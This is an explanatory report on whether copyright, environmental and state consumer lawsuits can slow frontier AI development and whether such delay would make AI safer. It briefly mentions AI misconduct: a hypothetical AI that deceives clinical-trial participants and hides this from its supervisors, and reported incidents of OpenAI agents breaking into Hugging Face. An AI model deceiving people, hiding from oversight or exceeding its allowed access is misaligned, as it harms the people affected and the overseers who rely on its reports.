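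In the nuclear, alfalfa and bacteria cases, the plaintiffs won by showing that an agency had skipped part of its review. The Supreme Court later made such cases harder to win or less useful to plaintiffs. In 1978, in another nuclear case, it told judges not to invent extra procedures for agencies. Its 2010 alfalfa decision made injunctions harder to get, and *Seven County* in 2025 narrowed what an agency has to study.

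### Video recorders and scanned books

Universal and Disney sued Sony in November 1976, a year after it began selling the Betamax recorder in the United States. They wanted the courts to outlaw the machine or make Sony redesign it so that it could not copy their films, according to Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*. Sony won at trial in 1979 and lost on appeal in 1981, but the appeals court suggested that a royalty might be better than a ban that would greatly harm the public.

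By the time Sony's Betamax case was before the Supreme Court, five million American households owned a video recorder. In January 1984 the court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that recording a program to watch later was fair use, and that Sony could sell a machine with substantial lawful uses even if some buyers infringed. The narrow vote suggests that Sony could have lost. But Sony and its competitors sold recorders throughout the seven-year case because no injunction ever took effect. Betamax later disappeared because buyers preferred the rival VHS format.

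Songwriters and music publishers sued Sony to keep digital audio tape recorders, which made near-perfect copies of music, off the American market. The threat of a ban led to a compromise, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which allowed private copying and put a levy on the equipment. The computer industry had persuaded Congress to leave hard drives out of the act, so music copying moved to computers, where the levy did not apply.

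The Authors Guild sued Google in September 2005 over its plan to scan library books and let people search them. Google kept scanning throughout the case, and by 2013 it had copied more than 20 million books. An appeals court held in 2015 that the search service was fair use, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016.

Google did lose a much larger project, which was to sell access to complete books. In 2008 it agreed to a settlement with authors and publishers that would have allowed this unless a book's copyright owner opted out. Owners would have received 63% of the revenue, and Google would have paid $60 for each book it had already scanned. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011 because it would have given Google rights over books whose owners had never agreed. Google could not sell complete books under fair use, which covered only search and short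 excerpts. The plan came out of the settlement talks, so its failure was not simply a loss caused by the lawsuit.

### Investment after the Napster ruling

A lawsuit can harm companies that nobody sues, because investors stop funding similar ideas. To find out whether this happened after the Napster ruling, Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, interviewed 31 founders and senior executives from technology firms, record companies and venture capital firms. According to Copyright Evidence's *Carrier (2012)*, he concluded that the ruling reduced innovation and left a "wasteland" for venture capital in digital music.

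His interviewees said lawsuits could frighten individuals as well as companies. Record companies had sued Napster's investors, who settled in 2006 and 2007 for a total of more than $100 million, by one estimate. One founder recalled being threatened with a personal lawsuit that would cost $15 million to $20 million to defend. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, some interviewees accepted the ruling against Napster as correct but thought the injunction required too much. A start-up that had to block every infringing file could not safely open, however good its filter was.

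The study has no comparison group, and it relies on what 31 people remembered about events up to a decade earlier. Many of them also had a stake in the story. TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation* lists a former Napster chief executive and the founders of several other music services among them. Carrier kept the quotations anonymous, but *Copyright and Innovation* (Carrier, 2013) explains that 28 people confirmed theirs and that the law review compared the other three people's quotations with recordings.

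The recording industry disputes Carrier's conclusion. Steven Marks, then general counsel of its trade association, counted more than 500 digital music services by 2013, ten times as many as a decade earlier. American revenue from such services had grown from under $200 million to over $4 billion in nine years. Marks also points out in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth* that venture investment in media and entertainment rose after the Grokster ruling. Carrier replies that this category includes televisions and sports facilities, and that recent investments do not disprove a "lost decade" after 2000.

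Both accounts could be partly right. Marks's figures begin about two years after Napster closed, so investors may have pulled out at first and returned once the record companies began to license more widely. In that case, the effect on independent start-ups was a delay of several years. The interviews cannot show how much of that delay the ruling caused, because technology shares collapsed in 2000 and venture capital became scarce almost everywhere.

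### Investment after the Cablevision ruling

Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School studied a ruling that instead favored the defendant, the cable company Cablevision. It had designed a video recorder that kept each customer's programs on the company's own servers. A trial judge ruled in March 2007 that this infringed copyright, but an appeals court reversed the decision in August 2008. The reversal also reassured companies that stored customers' files in the cloud.

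Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, compared venture investment in the United States, where the ruling applied, with investment in the European Union, where it did not. Using data on 243 cloud companies, they calculated cloud companies' share of all venture investment in information technology for each quarter from 2006 to 2010. If the American share rose more than the European share after the ruling, they attributed the difference to the ruling, a method called difference-in-differences.

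The American share rose by about 2.6 percentage points more. Lerner and Rafert estimated that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment in American cloud companies over two and a half years. Several checks support their finding. Investment in internet companies overall did not show the same rise. The effect was clear for companies that store customers' files, which were most exposed to copyright claims, but not for companies that sell ready-made software. Shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses also rose by more than 1% relative to the market within two days of the ruling.

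Average quarterly investment in American cloud companies rose by 41%, from $131 million to $185 million, and in European ones by 27%. The raw American increase adds up to about $540 million over ten quarters, less than even the lowest estimate of the ruling's effect. The estimate is higher because other technology investment was falling during the financial crisis, and the method assumes that investment in cloud companies would otherwise have fallen too. Cloud computing was also growing quickly for other reasons. The main comparison has only 40 observations, and its European half covers investment of only about $7 million to $9 million a quarter, so a few deals could change it noticeably. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud* (2017), a version by Lerner alone, the effect is no longer statistically significant when the sample includes companies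 that sell software and other services over the internet.

Lerner and Rafert also report that rulings against similar recorders in France and Germany reduced investment there. For France, the reduction is only relative: investment rose, but by less than in the rest of the European Union. In their data, French cloud companies received no venture investment in the three years before the French ruling and about $450,000 a quarter afterwards.

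The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which has since filed a brief supporting OpenAI, helped pay for the research. The results are still good evidence that copyright rulings can influence investors in start-ups, but much weaker evidence about the largest AI developers, for which even $1.3 billion is a small sum.

### How far a few famous cases can be trusted

Writers remember dramatic cases such as Napster and Calvert Cliffs more readily than lawsuits that changed nothing, so a list of famous cases probably exaggerates how much courts can affect a technology. Such a list also understates the effect of lawsuits in one way, since it cannot include companies that were never founded because an investor feared a lawsuit. The share of these cases in which a court caused a delay therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance that the next lawsuit will cause one.

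The cases are more useful for showing how the delays came about. Five conditions recur, though no case met all five. Because the list comes from these cases, it will fit them better than new ones.

### Five conditions, applied to frontier AI

The first condition is an early order. Judges acted against Napster and the bacteria test within eight months of the complaints, and against alfalfa in just over a year. Sony and Google faced no such order, and both had millions of users by the time of the final court decision. When Napster lost, judges usually presumed that copyright infringement caused irreparable harm. Samuelson finds that they stopped presuming this after a 2010 appeals ruling applied *eBay* to copyright. Judge Lee took the newer approach in refusing to restrict Anthropic's training. Building sites can still face early orders, as at Pine Island, and European privacy regulators can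 still issue them.

Plaintiffs also have an advantage when a technology depends on a central system that a court can shut down, as Napster did on its index. Frontier AI is similar, because a developer trains its model on a few large clusters and usually runs it on servers it controls. When Napster closed, its users could switch to other file-sharing software with a free download. A frontier training cluster is much harder to replace, so in this respect a court can stop frontier AI more easily than it could stop file sharing. But an order against one developer doesn't stop its rivals, and Chinese developers are largely outside the jurisdiction of American courts. Models that anyone can download are as hard to recall as file-sharing software.

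The third condition is that the technology needs government approval. Opponents of nuclear power could hold up 97 reactors by winning against one agency. No American statute requires a license to train a frontier model, so opponents have no equivalent approval to challenge. Data centers and power plants do need permits, but these come from many states, counties and agencies, and a defect in one permit does not affect the others. If Congress created a licensing system for frontier models, opponents could challenge the licensing agency's rules, and a single court ruling might delay every developer waiting for a license.

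Lawsuits most easily stop small or poorly funded defendants. By early 2001, Napster had raised about $17 million from venture capitalists but faced potential damages in the billions. Ross Intelligence closed four years before any court ruled against it. Google faced as much as $24 billion in damages when the media company Viacom accused YouTube of infringing 160,000 works, but it could afford to fight. The leading AI developers can also afford to fight. Personal liability might frighten their executives more than corporate damages do, but music publishers' first attempt to hold Anthropic's chief executive liable has failed for now.

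The last condition is that the defendant has no substitute for what the court takes away. Monsanto could not sell its seed without the department's approval, and Napster could not run its service without the index. Clearview AI lost most of its private customers but could still sell to the police. AI developers can usually buy different data or rent computing power elsewhere, though a very large site with its own power supply is hard to replace quickly.

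Among the pending cases, the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines comes closest to meeting these conditions. Colossus 2 depends on the turbines, the NAACP says they need a permit that xAI does not have, and xAI would struggle to replace their electricity at short notice. But xAI can pay for a long case, no judge had issued an early order by the end of October 2026, and a permanent power plant is due to replace the turbines.

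## Whether delay won through these lawsuits would make AI safer

If Judge Debra Brown ordered xAI to switch off its temporary turbines at Southaven, the neighbors would have cleaner air the same day. The order would make people safer from AI only if someone used the delay to make models safer or pass rules for them. Some of the strongest supporters of slowing AI development doubt this would happen.

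### Remedies that leave a model just as dangerous

In a 2023 online forum discussion of Remmelt Ellen's plan to fund lawsuits, one person who works on AI safety objected that an AI system running on geothermal power is no less dangerous than one running on coal. Likewise, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so after its developer had paid every author whose work the company copied.

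Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes the main problem with frontier AI as one of incentives, because developers create risks of catastrophe that other people bear. Copyright damages instead make developers pay for copyright holders' losses, which do not rise with the danger of the model.

Another participant in the 2023 discussion thought most artists would be content with royalties, which would not reduce the risk of human extinction. Ellen answered that artists also want developers to ask for their consent, and that the artists Ellen had talked to did not want large models reproducing their work at all. But most copyright owners in the Anthropic settlement accepted payment.

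These lawsuits also don't single out the most dangerous developers. Copyright owners sue companies that copied their work, and they prefer defendants that can pay. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law to slow frontier development, agreed to the largest settlement. An American or European court would have trouble enforcing an order against a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek.

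### What developers do with the time

A court that delays a developer doesn't tell it how to use the time. Meta used its wait in Europe to work on privacy safeguards, and xAI is replacing its temporary turbines with cleaner ones. Neither change makes a model less likely to escape control or to help a terrorist. A developer that has fallen behind might shorten its safety testing to catch up, though there is no public evidence that a lawsuit has caused this.

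Anthropic recently chose to postpone the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the model during those two weeks, according to Parekh (2026), and more than 100 employees are moving from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. A court order that shut down a data center would be much cruder than these measures, because it would take chips from safety researchers as well.

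Supporters of the lawsuits reply that any delay helps because it gives regulators and outside researchers more time. This is plausible, but late data centers would probably set total computing power back by only a few weeks, and legislatures rarely accomplish much in that time. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Copyright suits were pending when they did, but nobody has shown that the suits gave them more time.

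### An early argument about timelines

After programmers sued over GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, someone asked on a forum whether copyright suits were slowing the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The only person who replied thought the suits were probably speeding it up very slightly, by pushing developers to work on simulated data, and that training on a somewhat smaller data set would cause a delay of a few hours. This person cited Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly from records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself and became stronger.

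AlphaZero could teach itself because the rules of Go determine who won. A computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming in a similar way, but it can't check a history essay or legal advice that way. Losing all copyrighted text would also cause a delay of far more than a few hours, and probably weeks or months.

The reader who feared that the 2022 proposal would push developers toward reinforcement learning also thought that systems trained this way were more dangerous than language models, which learn by imitating what people write. Developers have since turned heavily to reinforcement learning because it works, so the lawsuits can have had little effect on that choice.

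In the discussion of Ellen's plan, one participant offered to contribute money if any of the cases was likely to end within 6 to 12 months, but thought a global moratorium was a better use of resources. Ellen replied that a moratorium would take even longer, noting that the world took from 1946 to 1968 to get a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The first fair use rulings on generative AI came almost two years after this exchange, and neither lawsuits nor a moratorium has stopped a frontier developer so far.

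### Secrecy and discovery

Lawsuits give developers a reason to say less about their training data. Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed the pirated collection Books3 as a source, and writers cited that paper when they sued Meta. Meta did not name the data sets it used to train the next version. Competition is another reason for secrecy, so the lawsuits may not have caused the change. But outsiders who don't know what data a model was trained on will find it harder to judge what information it might contain about, say, pathogens.

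There is some evidence that discovery forces developers to reveal much more than they would publish. It helped establish how Anthropic built its library of pirated books, and OpenAI had to hand over 20 million chats. But these disclosures concern copying, because that is what the plaintiffs have to prove. A copyright owner has no obvious right to see a developer's tests for bioweapons risk, and judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential.

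### Investors and smaller rivals

Good evidence shows that legal risk can deter investors from backing start-ups. Ross Intelligence couldn't raise money after Thomson Reuters sued it, and the research on Napster and Cablevision suggests that copyright rulings affect venture capital more widely. Investors in frontier developers have been much less cautious. According to Parekh, Anthropic went public at $83 a share, above its proposed range, despite the copyright warning in its filing.

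The same investors were also calm about a delay that Anthropic chose itself. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on November 30, the day Amodei announced the postponed training and the 14-day wait, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

If lawsuits drive small companies out of the market, the remaining developers might find it easier to agree on a slower pace, but they would also be the companies that campaigners most want to slow down.

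### Allies

The advocacy group MediaJustice expects every community that fights a data center to join a larger bloc against the industry. Its *Cracking the AI Empire* also argues that refusing data centers creates an opening for new policies. Of all the replies, this one has the most evidence. Voters backed restrictions on data centers in nearly every local ballot measure in November 2026, and Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks voters signaled that they are "unhappy about AI" and expects Democrats to regulate it more actively (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

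But most of those local fights took place at zoning boards and polling stations, and lawsuits played a small part. Voters who object to a data center's noise or its effect on their electricity bills may have no view on how fast AI should improve.

Critics of Ellen's plan feared that lawsuits would turn sympathetic employees of AI companies against the safety movement. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Dozens of copyright suits against their employers had not deterred them. This only partly tests the critics' fear, because authors and publishers brought those suits, not safety campaigners.

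### Whether American rulings help China

A court order in California doesn't bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. Hwang and Levine conclude that copyright suits could make the United States lose its lead in AI. They point out that China's 2023 rules require developers to respect intellectual property but exempt models not open to the public, including those for research and industry. In a paper on one of its models, DeepSeek named Anna's Archive, an online library full of pirated books, as a source of training text. China's central and local governments are also assembling public data sets for developers.

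Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* adds that strict American enforcement could hurt authors. If Chinese products won the world market because their makers could train on anything, China's looser copyright practices might become the norm everywhere.

Chinese courts do enforce copyright against AI companies. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court ordered the company to prevent further copies and pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, but refused to order the deletion of training data because the company had used someone else's model. Later that year a court in Hangzhou held a platform liable for letting users make and share add-on models for generating the same character, and awarded 30,000 yuan. Both cases were about output, and neither court stopped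 anyone from training a general-purpose model. Chinese developers therefore seem to face some copyright risk, but much less than American ones.

That advantage matters only if a lack of data is holding Chinese developers back, and most of the evidence suggests that the constraint is chips. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that computing power would probably be the decisive factor. By his figures, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. An analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* put the total computing power of Huawei's chips in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. Chan told a House committee that Chinese companies are short of both chips and capital and are working hard on efficiency to compensate.

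Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Anthropic attributes the narrow lead partly to smuggled chips and to Chinese companies' use of American computing power in foreign data centers. Anthropic has an interest in export controls because they hold back its competitors, and not everyone agrees that the controls work. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* notes that badly designed controls have often backfired, and that their value depends partly on how soon very powerful AI arrives.

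With a lead that short, a sweeping ruling could matter. If American developers could no longer use any copyrighted text and needed six months to recover, they would lose at least half the lead. But courts have not issued such a ruling, and developers could shorten the delay by licensing the best sources or training in Japan. A settlement the size of Anthropic's does not give China the lead. If computing power is decisive, long delays at several of the largest American data centers would help China more than the copyright cases have.

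People who want to slow AI by law face the same problem. Amodei would combine limits on American developers with tighter controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote use of data centers, and better protection against the theft or imitation of American models. A judge in a copyright or pollution case can't order any of those additional measures.

### Laws that address the danger itself

Several other legal routes deal more directly with the harm a model might do:

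| Route | What brings it into play | When it can take effect | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, privacy and environmental claims | Unlawful copying, data use or construction | Weeks for some regulators and building sites; years for a copyright ruling | The defendant, and others if an appeals court sets a precedent |
| Negligence and product liability | An injury | Usually years after the injury, but the prospect of paying can change behavior earlier | Any developer that a court can reach and that can pay |
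| The states' 2026 suits against OpenAI | False safety claims, harm to children, rogue AI agents | Probably years, unless OpenAI settles | OpenAI |
| Amodei's proposed pacing law | A model's capabilities and safeguards | Before training or release, once Congress has acted | Frontier developers under US law |

### Making developers pay for near misses

Under negligence law, an injured person must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if the developer was careful. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and he thinks strict liability would push developers to look for new safety methods instead of copying standard practice.

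Neither rule works for a catastrophe. If an AI system killed millions of people, the damages would bankrupt the developer many times over, and there might be no functioning court to award them. Weil's solution is to charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. His example works like this:

1. A company lets an AI system run a clinical trial. The system deceives people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total.
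2. The jury finds that deploying such a deceptive system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
3. The company pays the $2 billion as punitive damages. Each participant receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

The punitive award is 200 times the compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional, and courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil acknowledges both obstacles. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but they can't override the constitutional limit.

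The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the jury had chosen 0.02%, the award would have been $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on an estimate like this, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

These awards would rise with the danger of the model, unlike copyright damages. They would come late if judges had to develop the rules case by case, so Weil wants legislatures to write the rules in advance. He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy its model unless it convinced an insurer to cover it or set aside enough money itself.

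Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators act. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms, and worry that a reckless developer would ignore it. Weil concedes that his plan fails if an AI disaster comes without warning, because there would be no earlier near miss to sue over. His plan also misses some indirect effects. If Meta released a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a dangerous product to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for the harm that product caused.

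### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main accusation is that OpenAI deceived the public, and especially parents, by saying its products were safe when they were not. Most of the examples involve suicide, violence, delusions and bad medical advice.

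The suits also deal with the kinds of dangers that worry AI safety researchers. The states cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states accuse OpenAI of repeatedly releasing models without enough safety testing and of breaking a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI says it has built protections for children, is reviewing misaligned models, and has found nothing else close to the Hugging Face incident.

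Discovery would be more useful to safety researchers here than in a copyright case, because the states have to show what OpenAI knew about the risks and how it tested for them. A settlement could also require better testing. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, settling claims by nearly every state. Dozens of those states had sued in October 2023, almost three years earlier. The settlement applied only to Meta, which quickly urged competitors to adopt similar measures.

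If OpenAI settles on similar terms, the settlement will probably deal more with children and advertising claims than with the pace of development. OpenAI could also answer a deception claim by describing its products more honestly, without making them safer. The four nonprofits that sued five developers in November asked for much more, but they will have to persuade a judge to halt new models under a general unfair competition law.

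### Laws to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposes a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, with five parts:

- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
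- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
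- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The last two would slow development on purpose, and a developer could not escape them by paying a fee or moving to another county. Models with weak safeguards, which are more dangerous, would wait longer than models with strong ones. The law would also cover every American frontier developer. Amodei considers that essential, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk even if the others are careful.

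The plan has critics. When the 1,100 employees made their more general request in July, opponents called it naive about China and an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves. Others asked why the companies did not simply stop. Anthropic has since partly answered that question with a voluntary delay of 14 days, but this is less than a quarter of the shortest delay Amodei suggests for the law.

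Opponents could also challenge the testing agency's decisions in court, as opponents of nuclear power did with licensing decisions, and developers could sue to make the agency decide faster.

Congress hasn't passed any of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and doubts that enough Republicans would join Democrats to override the veto. Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. The Clean Air Act and the Copyright Act are already in force, though they fit the danger poorly.
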